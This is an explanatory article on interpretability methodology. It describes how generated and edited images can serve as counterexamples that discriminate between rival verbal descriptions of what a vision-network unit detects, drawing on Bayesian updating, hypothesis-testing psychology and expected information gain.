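# Generating counterexample images to test descriptions of visual concepts

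## Why a few images fit many descriptions

Generating counterexample images is a way to test whether a verbal description of a visual concept is right. It comes mostly from interpretability research, which tries to explain what goes on inside trained neural networks. A vision network passes an image through layers of small computing elements, each of which returns a number. Researchers want to describe in ordinary words which images make a given element return a high number. They usually run a large collection of photographs through the network, take the dozen or so that score highest, and write down what they share. But any dozen photographs share many features, and the photographs alone don't show which of those features produce the high scores. The same problem arises when a person or a program learns a concept from a few labelled examples. With an image generator, a researcher can generate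 an image that fits one candidate description but not another, and see how the network responds.

### Dogs on leashes

Take an element whose fifteen highest-scoring photographs all show dogs on leashes. At least four descriptions fit them:

- "dog"
- "dog on a leash"
- "leash"
- "dog on a leash, or trumpet"

A researcher who collects more photographs of leashed dogs will get nowhere. All four descriptions predict a high number for every one of them, so the high numbers, when they arrive, favour none of the four. Bayes' rule makes the point exactly. Write P(d) for the credence in a description d before the test, and P(r | d) for the probability that d gives to the response r. After the test, the odds between two descriptions are

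P(d₁ | r) / P(d₂ | r) = [P(r | d₁) / P(r | d₂)] × [P(d₁) / P(d₂)]

Adding one more image of a leashed dog, or ten thousand more, doesn't change the odds between d₁ and d₂, because P(r | d₁) and P(r | d₂) are equal for each one, which makes their ratio 1.

An image of a dog running loose, by contrast, rules out at least one description whatever number the network returns, because "dog" predicts a high number and the other three descriptions predict a low one. If the number is low, "dog" is ruled out, and telling the other three apart takes two more images, one of a leash without a dog and one of a trumpet.

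| Image | "dog" | "dog on a leash" | "leash" | "dog on a leash, or trumpet" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another dog on a leash | high | high | high | high |
| Dog with no leash | high | low | low | low |
| Leash on a hook, no dog | low | low | high | low |
| Trumpet | low | low | low | high |

The original fifteen photographs are some evidence against "dog", since an element that responded equally to all dogs should have some loose ones in its top fifteen. This evidence is limited because the collection may hold few loose dogs. The element may also return 5.0 for leashed dogs and 4.8 for loose ones, in which case leashed dogs fill the whole list even though the element responds strongly to every dog.

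The example is adapted from Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), who built 85 artificial neurons with known behaviour to test labelling methods in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*. One responds to a dog only when a leash is also in the picture, and another responds to a dog or a musical instrument. Trained networks pose the same problem. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron that fires for cartons but may be labelled "cat" because cats often sit in cartons, and a "spiderweb" neuron that is mistaken for a "spider" neuron. The paper also explains why averaging over more top images does not help. In its simplified model, the numerical summary of each top image is the sum of a carton part and a cat part, so the average still contains both.

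A description such as "dog on a leash, or trumpet" can sound silly and still be right, because a network need not divide up the world into the tidy categories people prefer. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) reports a neuron that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes. MILAN, the paper's automatic labelling method, missed the cupcakes. Another neuron in the paper responds to patches of grass near animals but not to grass alone, much as "dog on a leash" requires both a dog and a leash.

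### The terms

A unit is one neuron, channel or feature direction in a vision network, treated as a function from an image to a number. (A channel applies one detector at every position in the image; a feature direction is a weighted combination of neurons.) *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word just as broadly, for any function of the input that returns a single number. The number is the unit's activation for that image, and the unit fires when its activation exceeds a stated threshold. Hernandez and colleagues set the threshold at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, while *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) kept only the top 0.5%, so a unit may fire for loose dogs at one threshold but not the other.

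Exemplars are the images from which somebody inferred a description: the fifteen leashed dogs, or a learner's few labelled examples. A description is a statement in natural language of which images make a unit fire, or which images fall under a concept. Its extension is the set of images to which it applies. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, take this view of descriptions for units that read text, where the extension is a set of strings, and it carries over to images directly. Let f(x) be the activation for image x, η the threshold and E(d) the extension of description d. Then d is correct when, for every image x,

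f(x) > η if and only if x is in E(d).

A description can therefore fail because the unit does not activate on an image that fits the description, or because it activates on one that doesn't.

Rival descriptions all fit the exemplars but disagree about some other image. There are always a great many possible extensions to disagree about. Suppose that only twenty images existed besides the fifteen exemplars. Each of the twenty could lie inside or outside the extension, which makes 2²⁰, or about a million, different extensions that contain all fifteen exemplars. Most of them have no short name in English, but plenty do, and English has the word "or". A gerrymandered description is one that fits the evidence by joining or carving up categories in a way people find arbitrary, as the trumpet one does. (The philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue" is the classic specimen.)

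A probe is an image that a researcher makes or chooses to test a description. A discriminating probe lies inside the extension of one rival description and outside that of another, so the two predict different responses to it. The loose dog is a discriminating probe for "dog" and "leash", but a sixteenth leashed dog is not, because it fits both. When several discriminating probes are available, a researcher can rank them by expected information gain, the average amount by which each should reduce uncertainty. A counterexample is an image whose actual response contradicts what a description predicts. If the unit does not respond to the loose dog, that image is a counterexample to "dog". The three remaining descriptions have passed one test, but nothing yet shows that any of them is correct.

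### Where the answer comes from

To find out how a unit responds to a probe image, the researcher runs the network on the image and reads the unit's activation, which is definitive.

A concept learned from a few examples is less simple, because the program's concept may differ from the one the person had in mind. Suppose a woman trains a program on five photographs of leashed dogs, all labeled "yes", and somebody then generates a picture of a loose dog. If the program returns "no" and she says "yes", the picture is a counterexample to "dog" as a description of the program's concept, but it fits "dog" as a description of hers. Anyone who runs such a test has to decide beforehand which concept the description is about. People are also less consistent than programs. The woman may never have considered loose dogs before seeing the picture, and may decide on the spot.

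The difference between the two concepts is often worth finding. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) looked for it in models trained on large datasets rather than on a few examples, but the logic is the same. They generated images of a target object with and without an attribute that the model might be using. They found that CLIP, a model that matches images to text, recognises teachers partly by the classroom behind them, and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, even though a pedestrian detector is meant to find pedestrians wherever they are.

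### From labelling to testing

In 2017, Bau and colleagues made the labelling of units systematic with a method called Network Dissection. They assembled images in which annotators had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of 1,197 concepts appears. For each unit, they took the image regions where its activations were in the top 0.5% and measured how much these overlapped with each concept's regions, dividing the area in both by the area in either. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04, and it was labelled with the concept that had the highest ratio.

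This is better than looking at fifteen photographs, since the ratio falls when the concept appears in many places where the unit is inactive. It would still fail on the leash example. If a unit marks exactly the dogs on leashes, and these make up 30% of the dog area in the collection, the ratio for "dog" is 0.30, more than seven times the cutoff. The method cannot choose "dog on a leash" instead, because its vocabulary holds only single concepts. Bau and colleagues also showed human raters fifteen top images per unit and asked whether a phrase described most of the highlighted patches. In the last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of the method's labels, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. But a rater who sees fifteen leashed dogs will accept both "dog" and "dog on a leash".

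Oikarinen and colleagues give a small example of this flaw. A unit fires only for pets, and the test set contains two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A rater who sees only the images that make the unit fire will find that "animal" and "pet" both describe them perfectly. The rater never sees the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which would show that "animal" is too broad.

In 2022, MILAN replaced the fixed vocabulary with free-form phrases. Hernandez and colleagues trained its model on about 60,000 descriptions of units from human annotators, three for each unit. MILAN favours phrases that people would use much more often for a unit's exemplars than for units in general, so its descriptions tend to be specific. For the leashed dogs, it would favour "dog on a leash" over "dog". But this preference comes from how people describe sets of pictures, and the input is still fifteen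 top images, so MILAN cannot detect if the unit in fact fires for all dogs.

Huang and colleagues made the sharpest criticism, in work on language models. They tested 300 descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older text model, sampled from those that GPT-4 itself had scored highest. On average, only 64% of the test strings that fitted a description activated the neuron, and only 50% of the strings that activated it fitted the description. They then replaced a neuron's value during a computation with its value from a different input, to see whether the model's output changed as the description implied, and found little or no effect. Rott Shaham and colleagues cite this work when they call such labels "unreliable as causal descriptions" without further experiments. "Causal" here covers both what in the input makes a unit fire and how its firing affects the rest of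 the network. Test images provide evidence about what makes the unit fire, but not about whether the network uses the result.

Tests using generated images followed within a year. MAIA (Rott Shaham and colleagues) gave a vision-language model tools to make and edit its own test images. *CoSy* (Kopf and colleagues, 2024) generated pictures from a unit's label and checked whether the unit responded to them more than to a reference set. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a concept and an image generator draws five pictures of it. The unit's average activation on those pictures is added to a record that guides the next proposal. In one run, the label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting". But LINE looks for pictures that activate the unit more strongly, not pictures for which rival descriptions make different predictions, so it could settle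 on "dog on a leash" without ever testing a leash with no dog.

*From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman et al., 2026) tested human brain regions that had been matched to 260 visual concepts by searching for strong responses. It compared each region's response to pictures of the concept with its response to edited copies that lacked the concept, and to pictures of related things, such as a beach or a wave for "person surfing". Over 70% of the regions failed. This figure calls for some caution because most of the responses came from a model that predicts brain scans, not from a scanner. The test is also strict, since each picture has to produce a stronger response than every one of its edited copies.

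### What generated images add

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written prompt, such as "a leash hanging on a hook in an empty hallway". The common kind starts from random noise and removes it in steps, each guided by the prompt. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so one prompt can produce many pictures.

An image-editing model takes an existing picture, along with an instruction ("replace the leash with bare pavement") or a mask over the region to change. It returns an altered copy in which, ideally, everything else stays the same.

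Researchers can also search existing photographs for images that distinguish between descriptions. For each top image, Bouanani and colleagues search the collection for the most similar image on which the unit's activation is below its average. This works well for cats and cartons, because photographs of cats outside cartons are common. It works badly when two features nearly always occur together. Huang and colleagues calculate the chance of finding a counterexample for a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as "2000 and 2001". If a fraction p of texts contains "2001", the chance that five random texts include one is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or about 5p for small p. If, for example, one photograph in 100,000 shows a leash and no dog, five random photographs have about one chance in 20,000 of including an image that distinguishes "leash" from "dog on a leash". An image generator can produce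 such an image from one prompt, provided that it does not add a dog.

Some useful pictures do not exist as photographs. Rott Shaham and colleagues made an image of a horse with antelope horns to see whether a unit responded to the horns or to the animal that normally has them. Real photographs also differ in too many ways at once. A loose dog is usually in a park, while a leashed one is on a pavement with somebody's hand at the edge of the frame. If the unit fires for the leashed dog but not the loose one, the pavement or the hand might be responsible. If only the leash is edited out of the pavement photograph, neither can explain a difference in the unit's response to the original and edited versions.

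## Finding rival descriptions and choosing an image that separates them

Editing the leash out of a photograph helps only if the researcher already suspects that the unit responds to leashes. The procedure therefore starts with a pool of rival descriptions, which limits the images that researchers will consider testing. If no description mentions trumpets, for example, nobody will think to show a trumpet to a unit that seems to detect dogs.

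### Producing the rivals

The easy way to get rivals is to show the exemplars to a language model that accepts images and ask what they have in common. The researcher asks several times, in separate conversations, so that one answer doesn't influence the next, but the answers often repeat anyway. *HypoSpace* (2025) is a benchmark that asks language models for many different hypotheses that fit the same data, on three tasks small enough for a program to list every valid answer. Even the strongest reasoning models of the time gave mostly valid answers with many duplicates, and they found a smaller share of the valid hypotheses when there were more to find. The benchmark didn't use photographs, but the problem is probably at least as bad with them, because fifteen photographs fit far more descriptions than any program could list. Duplicates can also be worded differently. "Leashed dog" and "dog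 on a lead" apply to exactly the same images, so no image can separate them.

A more methodical approach is to alter the leading description in a few fixed ways. Suppose the leading description is "dog on a leash", and all fifteen dogs are on pavements and pulling at their leashes.

| Change | Rival | Image that separates it from "dog on a leash" |
|---|---|---|
| Broader | "animal on a leash" | Goat on a leash |
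| Narrower | "dog on a taut leash" | Dog sitting beside its owner, leash slack |
| Correlated context | "pavement" | Empty pavement |
| Conjunction | "dog on a leash, on a pavement" | Dog on a leash on a beach |
| Disjunction | "dog on a leash, or trumpet" | Trumpet |

For the first four changes, the researcher can draw on the photographs or on ordinary knowledge of categories. The photographs don't help with the disjunction, because "or cupcake" fits them as well as "or trumpet". Using the 1,197 concepts in Network Dissection's vocabulary would give more than a thousand such rivals. The researcher can look for hints among images with middling activations, but otherwise has to pick a few of these rivals or ignore them all.

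The two ways of producing rivals combine well. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that keeps a small pool of plain-English rules about scenes of coloured blocks. After each experiment, the program has a language model rewrite the rules that fit the results worst and keeps the good ones unchanged.

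Each description also needs a starting probability, or prior. Piriyakulkij and colleagues made it inversely proportional to the number of words in the description. For the four rivals in the leash example, this gives 0.41 to "dog", 0.10 to "dog on a leash", 0.41 to "leash" and 0.07 to the trumpet rival. Length is a crude guide, since most people who had seen the fifteen photographs would consider "dog on a leash" much more likely than "leash".

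### When the right description is missing

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the descriptions in the pool, even if none of them is right. Suppose that the unit fires for any animal on a leash, and that the pool holds only the four descriptions from the leash example. The unit does not fire for a loose dog, a leash on a hook or a trumpet, which rules out "dog", "leash" and the trumpet rival respectively. "Dog on a leash" now has a probability of 1, although it is wrong. A goat on a leash would show this, but a tester who makes only discriminating probes has no reason to try one, because "dog on a leash" has no rivals left in the pool.

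Testing sometimes reveals that the right description is missing from the pool. If the unit fires for all dogs and also for trumpets, its responses to a loose dog and a trumpet together rule out all four descriptions, which is a clear sign that the right one was never included. However, the loose dog alone would leave only "dog", and a tester who stopped there would not try the trumpet and would miss the error.

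*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) measured the effect of a missing description. In the game, a player works out a hidden rule about pictures of coloured blocks by proposing new scenes and learning whether each one fits. A program with the vocabulary of the rules built in won 95.5% of its games, failing only on a rule that its vocabulary could not express. Seven of the ten people who tried that rule worked it out.

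The researcher can partly fix this by asking, after each response, for new descriptions that fit all the results so far. Before accepting the last remaining description, the researcher also applies the changes in the table to it again. In this example, that would produce the description "animal on a leash", which would lead to the goat image.

### Positive and negative tests

People often start with a single favourite description rather than a pool. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) distinguishes two ways to test it. A positive test uses an instance that the description covers, such as another leashed dog for "dog on a leash", and a negative test uses one that it excludes, such as a loose dog.

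They were responding to a well-known experiment in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960). Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a rule. The students wrote down other sets of three numbers and their reasons for choosing them, and Wason told them whether each set conformed. They were to announce the rule once they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude".

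Six students announced the correct rule at the first attempt. Another 22 began with a wrong rule, nearly always one that was too narrow, such as "increasing intervals of two", and one student announced nothing. The ratio of sets that conflicted with a student's stated reasons to sets that agreed with them averaged 1.79 for the successful six and 0.24 for the 22. The six also tried more sets, 8 on average against 3.7. After Wason told a student that a rule was wrong, the student's next set still fitted that rule more than half the time. Three students announced the same rule again in different words, as a language model does when it offers "dog on a lead" as a new idea.

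Wason also gives a visual example, based on an earlier experiment with 81 cards that vary in shape, colour, number of figures and number of borders. Suppose the concept is "red figures", which covers 27 cards, and a player guesses "red circles", which covers 9. If the player tries all nine red circles, every answer will be yes. Trying a single red square or red cross would also get a yes, which would show that the guess is too narrow.

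The same argument holds for any description d that is too narrow. Let T be the set of images that make the unit fire, and suppose that the extension E(d) is only a part of T. The unit then fires on every positive test, as d predicts, so no number of positive tests can show that d is wrong. Only an image in T but outside E(d) can do that, which means a negative test on which the unit fires. A picture of a teapot that doesn't make the unit fire is also a negative test of "dog on a leash", but it doesn't separate that description from "dog", which predicts the same result.

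Wason built his game around this trap, and Klayman and Ha pointed out that descriptions can go wrong in other ways. They list five possible relations between a hypothesis and the truth:

| Description compared with the images that make the unit fire | Can a positive test expose it? | Can a negative test expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow ("dog on a leash", when the unit fires for all dogs) | No | Yes |
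| Too broad ("dog", when the unit fires only for leashed dogs) | Yes | No |
| Partly overlapping ("dog on a leash", when the unit fires for dogs on pavements) | Yes | Yes |
| No overlap | Yes, every time | Yes |
| Identical | No | No |

A description that fits the exemplars can't be in the fourth row, since it shares some images with T. The second row is the reverse of Wason's case. If "dog" is too broad, images without dogs won't activate the unit, as the description predicts, so only more images of dogs can reveal the error.

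In practice a tester doesn't know which row applies, but can make an estimate. Let t be the share of all images that make the unit fire, and h the share that the description covers. Let z⁺ be the chance that a random image covered by the description fails to make the unit fire, and z⁻ the chance that a random image outside it succeeds. Klayman and Ha derive the relation

z⁺ = 1 − t/h + z⁻ × (1 − h)/h

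If the description covers about as many images as the unit fires on, so that h = t, this reduces to z⁺ = z⁻ × (1 − t)/t. For a unit that fires on one image in a hundred, z⁺ is 99 times z⁻, so a random image that fits the description is 99 times as likely to expose an error as one that doesn't. Testing examples that fit the hypothesis, as Wason's students did, is therefore a sensible default for rare features, which most units seem to detect.

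Testing random negatives is inefficient when the description is too narrow. Suppose that 1% of images show dogs, that 30% of those dogs are leashed, and that the unit fires for every dog. For the description "dog on a leash", z⁺, the share of matching images that fail to activate the unit, is zero. z⁻, the share of non-matching images that activate it, is 0.007/0.997, or about one in 142. A tester would therefore need about 142 random negatives, on average, to find a counterexample. Thinking of the rival description "dog" would let the tester request an image of an unleashed dog and find a counterexample with that single image.

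An easier way to catch this error is to start from images known to make the unit fire and check whether the description covers them. In this example, 70% of such photographs show loose dogs, so a small random sample would almost certainly include one. The usual top fifteen can all show leashed dogs because they are not chosen at random. This method can also only use photographs already in the collection.

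Language models share the students' habit, which matters if a language model proposes the test images. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) gave 12 models a version of Wason's game with categories in place of numbers. The player might see three vertebrates when the hidden category is "animal", and proposes other sets of three until it can name the category. The best model, GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75% of the games. Models that relied more on positive tests tended to solve fewer (rank correlation −0.78).

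Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, found the same tendency in 11 models that played the game with numbers, and tried two prompts borrowed from psychology. In one, the model was told to pick a property of its last set of numbers and reverse it. In the other, it was told to find two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. The prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Those figures match the average for the six models that reasoned at length before answering. Among the other five, the two-rule prompt lowered the success rate from 19% to 13%. In both studies the hidden rules were mostly broader than the obvious first guess, so the games favour negative testing by design.

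The two-rule prompt goes back to a version of Wason's game by Tweney and colleagues, which Klayman and Ha discuss. The experimenter sorted the sets of numbers into "DAX" and "MED" instead of right and wrong. Players did much better because they treated DAX and MED as two hypotheses and ran positive tests of each. They did so even though they made even fewer negative tests than usual. A pool of rival descriptions works the same way. An image of a loose dog is a negative test of "dog on a leash" and a positive test of "dog", so a tester who has both descriptions in mind need not worry about which kind of test to run and can choose images by how many rivals they are likely to remove.

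### Expected information gain

Each card in a set shows an X or a T, large or small, black or white, on the left or on the right. If the rule involves only one feature, there are eight possible rules. Learning that a small black X on the left fits the rule eliminates "large", "white", "T" and "right" all at once. Klayman and Ha call this "focusing", a term from Bruner, Goodnow and Austin. Each well-chosen card halves the list, so three cards are enough. A computer can choose such cards without difficulty, but Klayman and Ha say that people rarely manage it, since it takes careful planning and a good memory.

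Expected information gain extends the idea to rivals with unequal probabilities. If the rivals have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty among them is their entropy,

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

which is measured in bits. Four equally likely rivals have an entropy of 2 bits, and a single certain one has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain of a probe x is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the response r:

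EIG(x) = H(p) − Σᵣ P(r | x) H(p given r)

When every rival predicts a definite yes or no, there is a shortcut. Let q be the total probability of the rivals that predict "fires". Then

EIG(x) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

This gain equals the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. Each description fixes the response, so the uncertainty about the description and the response together is H(p). That total also equals the uncertainty about the response plus the average uncertainty about the description once the response is known. The gain is H(p) minus this average, so it equals the uncertainty about the response. It is largest, at 1 bit, when q is one half, and zero when all the rivals agree.

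With four equally likely rivals, the initial uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Shown a loose dog, the unit fires with probability ¼, which leaves only "dog" and 0 bits of uncertainty. It stays silent with probability ¾, which leaves three equally likely rivals and log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 1.19 bits, so the expected gain is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits. The table gives the expected gain for four probes, first with equal priors and then with priors of 0.40 for "dog", 0.35 for "dog on a leash", 0.24 for "leash" and 0.01 for the trumpet rival.

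| Probe | Rivals that predict "fires" | Gain, equal priors (bits) | Gain, unequal priors (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with leash | All four | 0 | 0 |
| Dog without leash | "dog" | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Leash alone | "leash" | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Trumpet | "dog on a leash, or trumpet" | 0.81 | 0.08 |

With equal priors, a loose dog beside a trumpet is a better test image than any of these. It fits "dog" and the trumpet rival but neither of the others, so it gives a full bit of information, and a second image then identifies the right description. This is only slightly faster than testing the loose dog, the leash and the trumpet one after another, which takes 2.25 images on average. The picture is also more crowded, and if the unit fires for something else in it, such as the shine of the brass, the tester will attribute the response to the wrong description.

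With the unequal priors, the trumpet drops from joint first to a distant third. Suppose the tester shows the loose dog and then the leash, and the unit fires for neither. "Dog on a leash" now has a probability of 0.35/0.36, or 0.97, and showing a trumpet would gain only 0.18 bits. A tester who stops at 95% confidence would stop here. If the unit does fire for trumpets, that tester will have the wrong description despite choosing the most informative image at every step.

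An efficient tester rarely tests rivals with low priors. This is reasonable if the priors are right, but a prior of 0.01 for a disjunction is usually a guess, and networks do contain units such as the one for dog faces and cupcakes. One precaution is to reserve a fixed number of probes for unlikely rivals, whatever their expected gain. Another is to test several of them with one image. If the pool held ten disjunctions with a probability of 0.01 each, an image containing all ten extra objects would have an expected gain of 0.47 bits. If the unit did not respond, that would count against all ten, provided that crowding had not suppressed the response.

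Real predictions are less definite than this. The image generator may add a dog to the picture of the leash on the hook, or the response may fall just short of the threshold. If the response contradicts the right description one time in ten, the three useful probes in the table provide 0.51, 0.40 and 0.02 bits instead of 0.97, 0.80 and 0.08. No single image can then rule out a description for certain, so the tester needs several pictures of loose dogs.

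The formula ranks candidate images but doesn't generate them. Piriyakulkij and colleagues used a language model for that too. For each rule in the pool, the model proposes experiments that would support it and experiments that would falsify it, and the program runs the proposal with the highest expected gain. Computing the gain requires each rule's predictions, so a second language model turns the rule into code, which the program runs on a text version of the scene. No such code exists for "dog on a leash" and a photograph. A language model would have to judge whether the description covers the proposed image, and it will sometimes be wrong. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, most models agreed with a human annotator on 85% to 95% of judgments about whether items belonged to a category.

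### From chemical mechanisms to descriptions

Statisticians worked out this way of choosing experiments in the 1960s. Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, considered how to find the mechanism behind a phenomenon when theory suggests several, each leading to a different mathematical model. They proposed choosing experiments one at a time, using the results so far to choose the next. Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, give the criterion as "entropy at input - expected entropy at output", which is the expected information gain.

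For models with continuous outputs, the expected entropy involves a difficult integral, so Box and Hill maximised an upper bound instead. For each pair of models, the bound measures how far apart their predictions are for a given experiment and weights the result by the product of the two models' probabilities. For yes-or-no predictions that all have the same error rate, it is proportional to q(1 − q), which ranks probes in the same order as the coin formula. Meeter and colleagues found it strange to maximise an upper bound rather than a lower one. They also noted that an experiment can score well by separating two models that are already very unlikely given the data, if their predictions differ enough. This is the opposite of neglecting the trumpet, and it can happen when some rivals make much sharper predictions than others.

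In their simulations, one coin in a set lands heads 45% of the time and the others 50%, and the experimenter has to find the odd one by choosing which coin to toss next. With three coins, this took about 1,500 tosses on average when the tosses were planned and about 2,700 when coins were picked at random. With six coins it took about 2,700 and 8,900, and with twelve about 6,100 and 24,200. Random tossing thus went from needing 1.8 times as many tosses with three coins to 4 times as many with twelve, because with more coins a random toss is more likely to go to one that is already unlikely to be the odd one.

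But the experimenter knew that exactly one coin was odd, and by how much. Sidik's *Kullback-Leibler Information Function and the Sequential Selection of Experiments* similarly assumes, for equations, that exactly one of a finite set of models is true. That may be a fair assumption for a chemist with four candidate mechanisms, but a researcher with four descriptions of a unit has much less reason to believe it.

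### Random images and single changes

When the pool of candidate descriptions is poor, images chosen to separate them can be less useful than random ones. In *Playing ZendoWorld*, random scenes had a higher expected gain than the scenes several AI players chose using their own, mostly wrong, hypotheses. Piriyakulkij and colleagues found that experiments proposed by language models did not consistently beat random ones, which is one reason to rank the proposals by calculation. A random image doesn't depend on the pool, so it can reveal a response that no description in the pool allows for.

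Generating images with randomised contents is a better way to get this benefit than using random photographs, because a unit that fires on one image in a hundred will be inactive for nearly all the photographs. The researcher lists the things that appear in the exemplars (dog, leash, pavement, hand), adds a few that don't, tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it, and generates an image of the resulting combination. About a quarter of these images will have a dog and no leash. Some will have combinations nobody would have planned, such as a hand holding a leash over an empty pavement.

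The third option is to change one feature at a time. The researcher takes an image that makes the unit fire and, in separate edits, removes the leash, removes the dog and replaces the pavement. The first two edits produce the loose dog and the leash alone, which are also the two best probes under the unequal priors. The results are easy to interpret even if the pool is bad. If removing either the dog or the leash eliminates the response, the response depends on both.

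This method is slower than focusing when there are many features. If exactly one of eight features matters, removing them one by one can take seven images, while removing half of the remaining candidates each time takes three. The method can also miss features that matter. Suppose the unit fires for a leash or a collar, and the dog in the starting image wears both. Removing either one alone changes nothing because the other is still there, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that neither matters unless they also tried removing both together. And if the researcher only removes things, they will never test whether the unit also fires for something absent from the starting image, such as a trumpet.

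The choice of method should therefore depend on how reliable the pool of descriptions is. *Playing ZendoWorld* recommends diverse or random experiments at first and planned ones once the hypotheses have become reliable. For a unit in a vision network, single edits are a good place to start, because the most likely mistake is to attribute a response to the dog when its surroundings caused it. Expected information gain is more useful later, when several descriptions still fit the results of the edits and each new image takes time or money to make and check. A few random combinations are worth including even then, because the calculation doesn't count the value of ruling out a description that nobody has thought of.

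## Making the test image by generation and by editing

Expected information gain can select a probe such as "dog without a leash", but any picture of a loose dog also shows a breed, a place and a kind of light. If the unit does not activate for a picture of a loose poodle on a lawn, the cause may be the missing leash, the breed or the setting. The researcher therefore needs a set of images that share the disputed attribute and differ in everything else. These can be new pictures or edited copies of photographs that already activate the unit.

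### Prompts that fix one attribute

For the loose dogs, the researcher writes one template and fills the gaps from lists:

"a photograph of a [labrador / terrier / greyhound] running loose on a [pavement / beach / kitchen floor / forest path / station platform]"

For the leashed dogs, "on a leash" replaces "loose" and the lists stay the same, so that leash and place don't vary together as they did in the original photographs. The exemplars' setting also belongs on the list, in case the unit doesn't activate without it.

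Some prompts imply the disputed attribute without naming it. "Taking her dog for a walk" will probably produce a leash, and "guide dog" a harness. Negation is also risky, because the word "leash" in "a dog with no leash" may be enough to produce one. Describing what should be there, such as a dog running loose with a bare neck, is safer.

Each prompt also needs several random seeds, which set the starting noise, so that accidents such as a stray strap in one picture average out. Five places with four seeds each make 20 images. Twenty seeds for the beach alone would make just as many, but they would only show how the unit responds to loose dogs on beaches, not whether the response holds in other places.

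A very plain prompt can miss what the unit detects. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) had a vision-language model list the objects in the five training images that activated a neuron most. They then generated eight images of each object from the prompt "a photograph of a [object]" and kept the object with the highest average activation. For two neurons this object was "water", but the generated images of water activated them much less than the best training photographs did. Each neuron responded to a particular kind of water. A tester who saw only the weak responses might have rejected water altogether instead of narrowing the description. Some prompts should therefore copy details from the exemplars, such as a taut red leash or wet paving stones.

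### The two-by-two design

Crossing the dog with the leash gives four kinds of image.

| | Leash | No leash |
|---|---|---|
| **Dog** | Dog on a leash: every rival predicts that the unit fires, so silence means the generated images lack something the exemplars have | Loose dog: tests "dog", the only rival that predicts firing |
| **No dog** | Leash on a hook: tests "leash", the only rival that predicts firing | Empty pavement: no rival predicts firing, so a response would point to the surroundings |

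The four rival descriptions lead to the same prediction for each of two images, the leashed dog and the empty pavement. Both images are still worth making because they can show that the right description is missing from the pool. If the unit doesn't activate for the generated leashed dogs, its failure to activate for the loose ones means very little.

The unit can fire or stay silent in each of four cells, which makes 16 possible patterns, and the rival descriptions predict only three of them. Some of the other patterns suggest new descriptions. For example, a unit that fires in every cell except the empty pavement fits "dog or leash". "Dog on a leash" and "dog on a leash, or trumpet" predict the same pattern, so telling them apart requires adding the trumpet as a third factor, which doubles the design to eight cells. Five factors would need 32 cells, or 640 images at 20 per cell, so a full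 design is practical only for the two or three features most in dispute.

The size of the activations also helps distinguish between descriptions. Suppose the average activation is 5.0 for leashed dogs, 1.4 for loose dogs, 1.1 for leashes alone and 0.9 for empty pavements. Adding a leash raises the activation by 3.6 when there is a dog and by 0.2 when there isn't. Statisticians call the difference between these effects, 3.4, an interaction, and it should be large if "dog on a leash" is right. If "leash" were right, the leash would add about as much without the dog as with it, and if "dog" were right, it would add almost nothing in either case.

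The design doesn't show whether the leash has to be attached to the dog. One of the artificial neurons that Rott Shaham and colleagues built activates whenever a dog and a leash appear in the same picture. A picture of a dog asleep under a leash on a hook would distinguish that neuron from one that activates only for a dog on a leash.

### Editing by instruction

In *InstructPix2Pix*, Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) built the first model that learned to edit images from human instructions, according to the survey *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024). They needed many pairs of images that differ by exactly one instructed edit to train it, and because such pairs are rare, they generated them.

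InstructPix2Pix started with 700 image captions, each paired with a handwritten editing instruction and a caption for the edited image. It trained the language model GPT-3 on these examples, then used it to generate about 454,000 more. In a typical example, the instruction "have her ride a dragon" changes "photograph of a girl riding a horse" to "photograph of a girl riding a dragon".

Next, Brooks and colleagues used the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion to turn each pair of captions into a pair of pictures. On its own, the model can produce very different animals for "a picture of a cat" and "a picture of a black cat", so they started both pictures from the same noise and used a technique called Prompt-to-Prompt. During some of the denoising steps, the second picture reuses the first one's attention weights, which link each word of the prompt to places in the image. The right number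 of steps depends on the edit, so they made 100 pairs of pictures for each pair of captions, drawing the share of steps at random between 10% and 90%. They kept the pairs in which the change between the pictures matched the change between the captions, as measured by CLIP. Finally, they trained a model to produce the second picture from the first picture and the instruction.

The finished model has two guidance settings. At each denoising step it predicts the noise e three times: with neither the image nor the instruction, with the image I alone, and with both the image and the instruction T. It combines the predictions as

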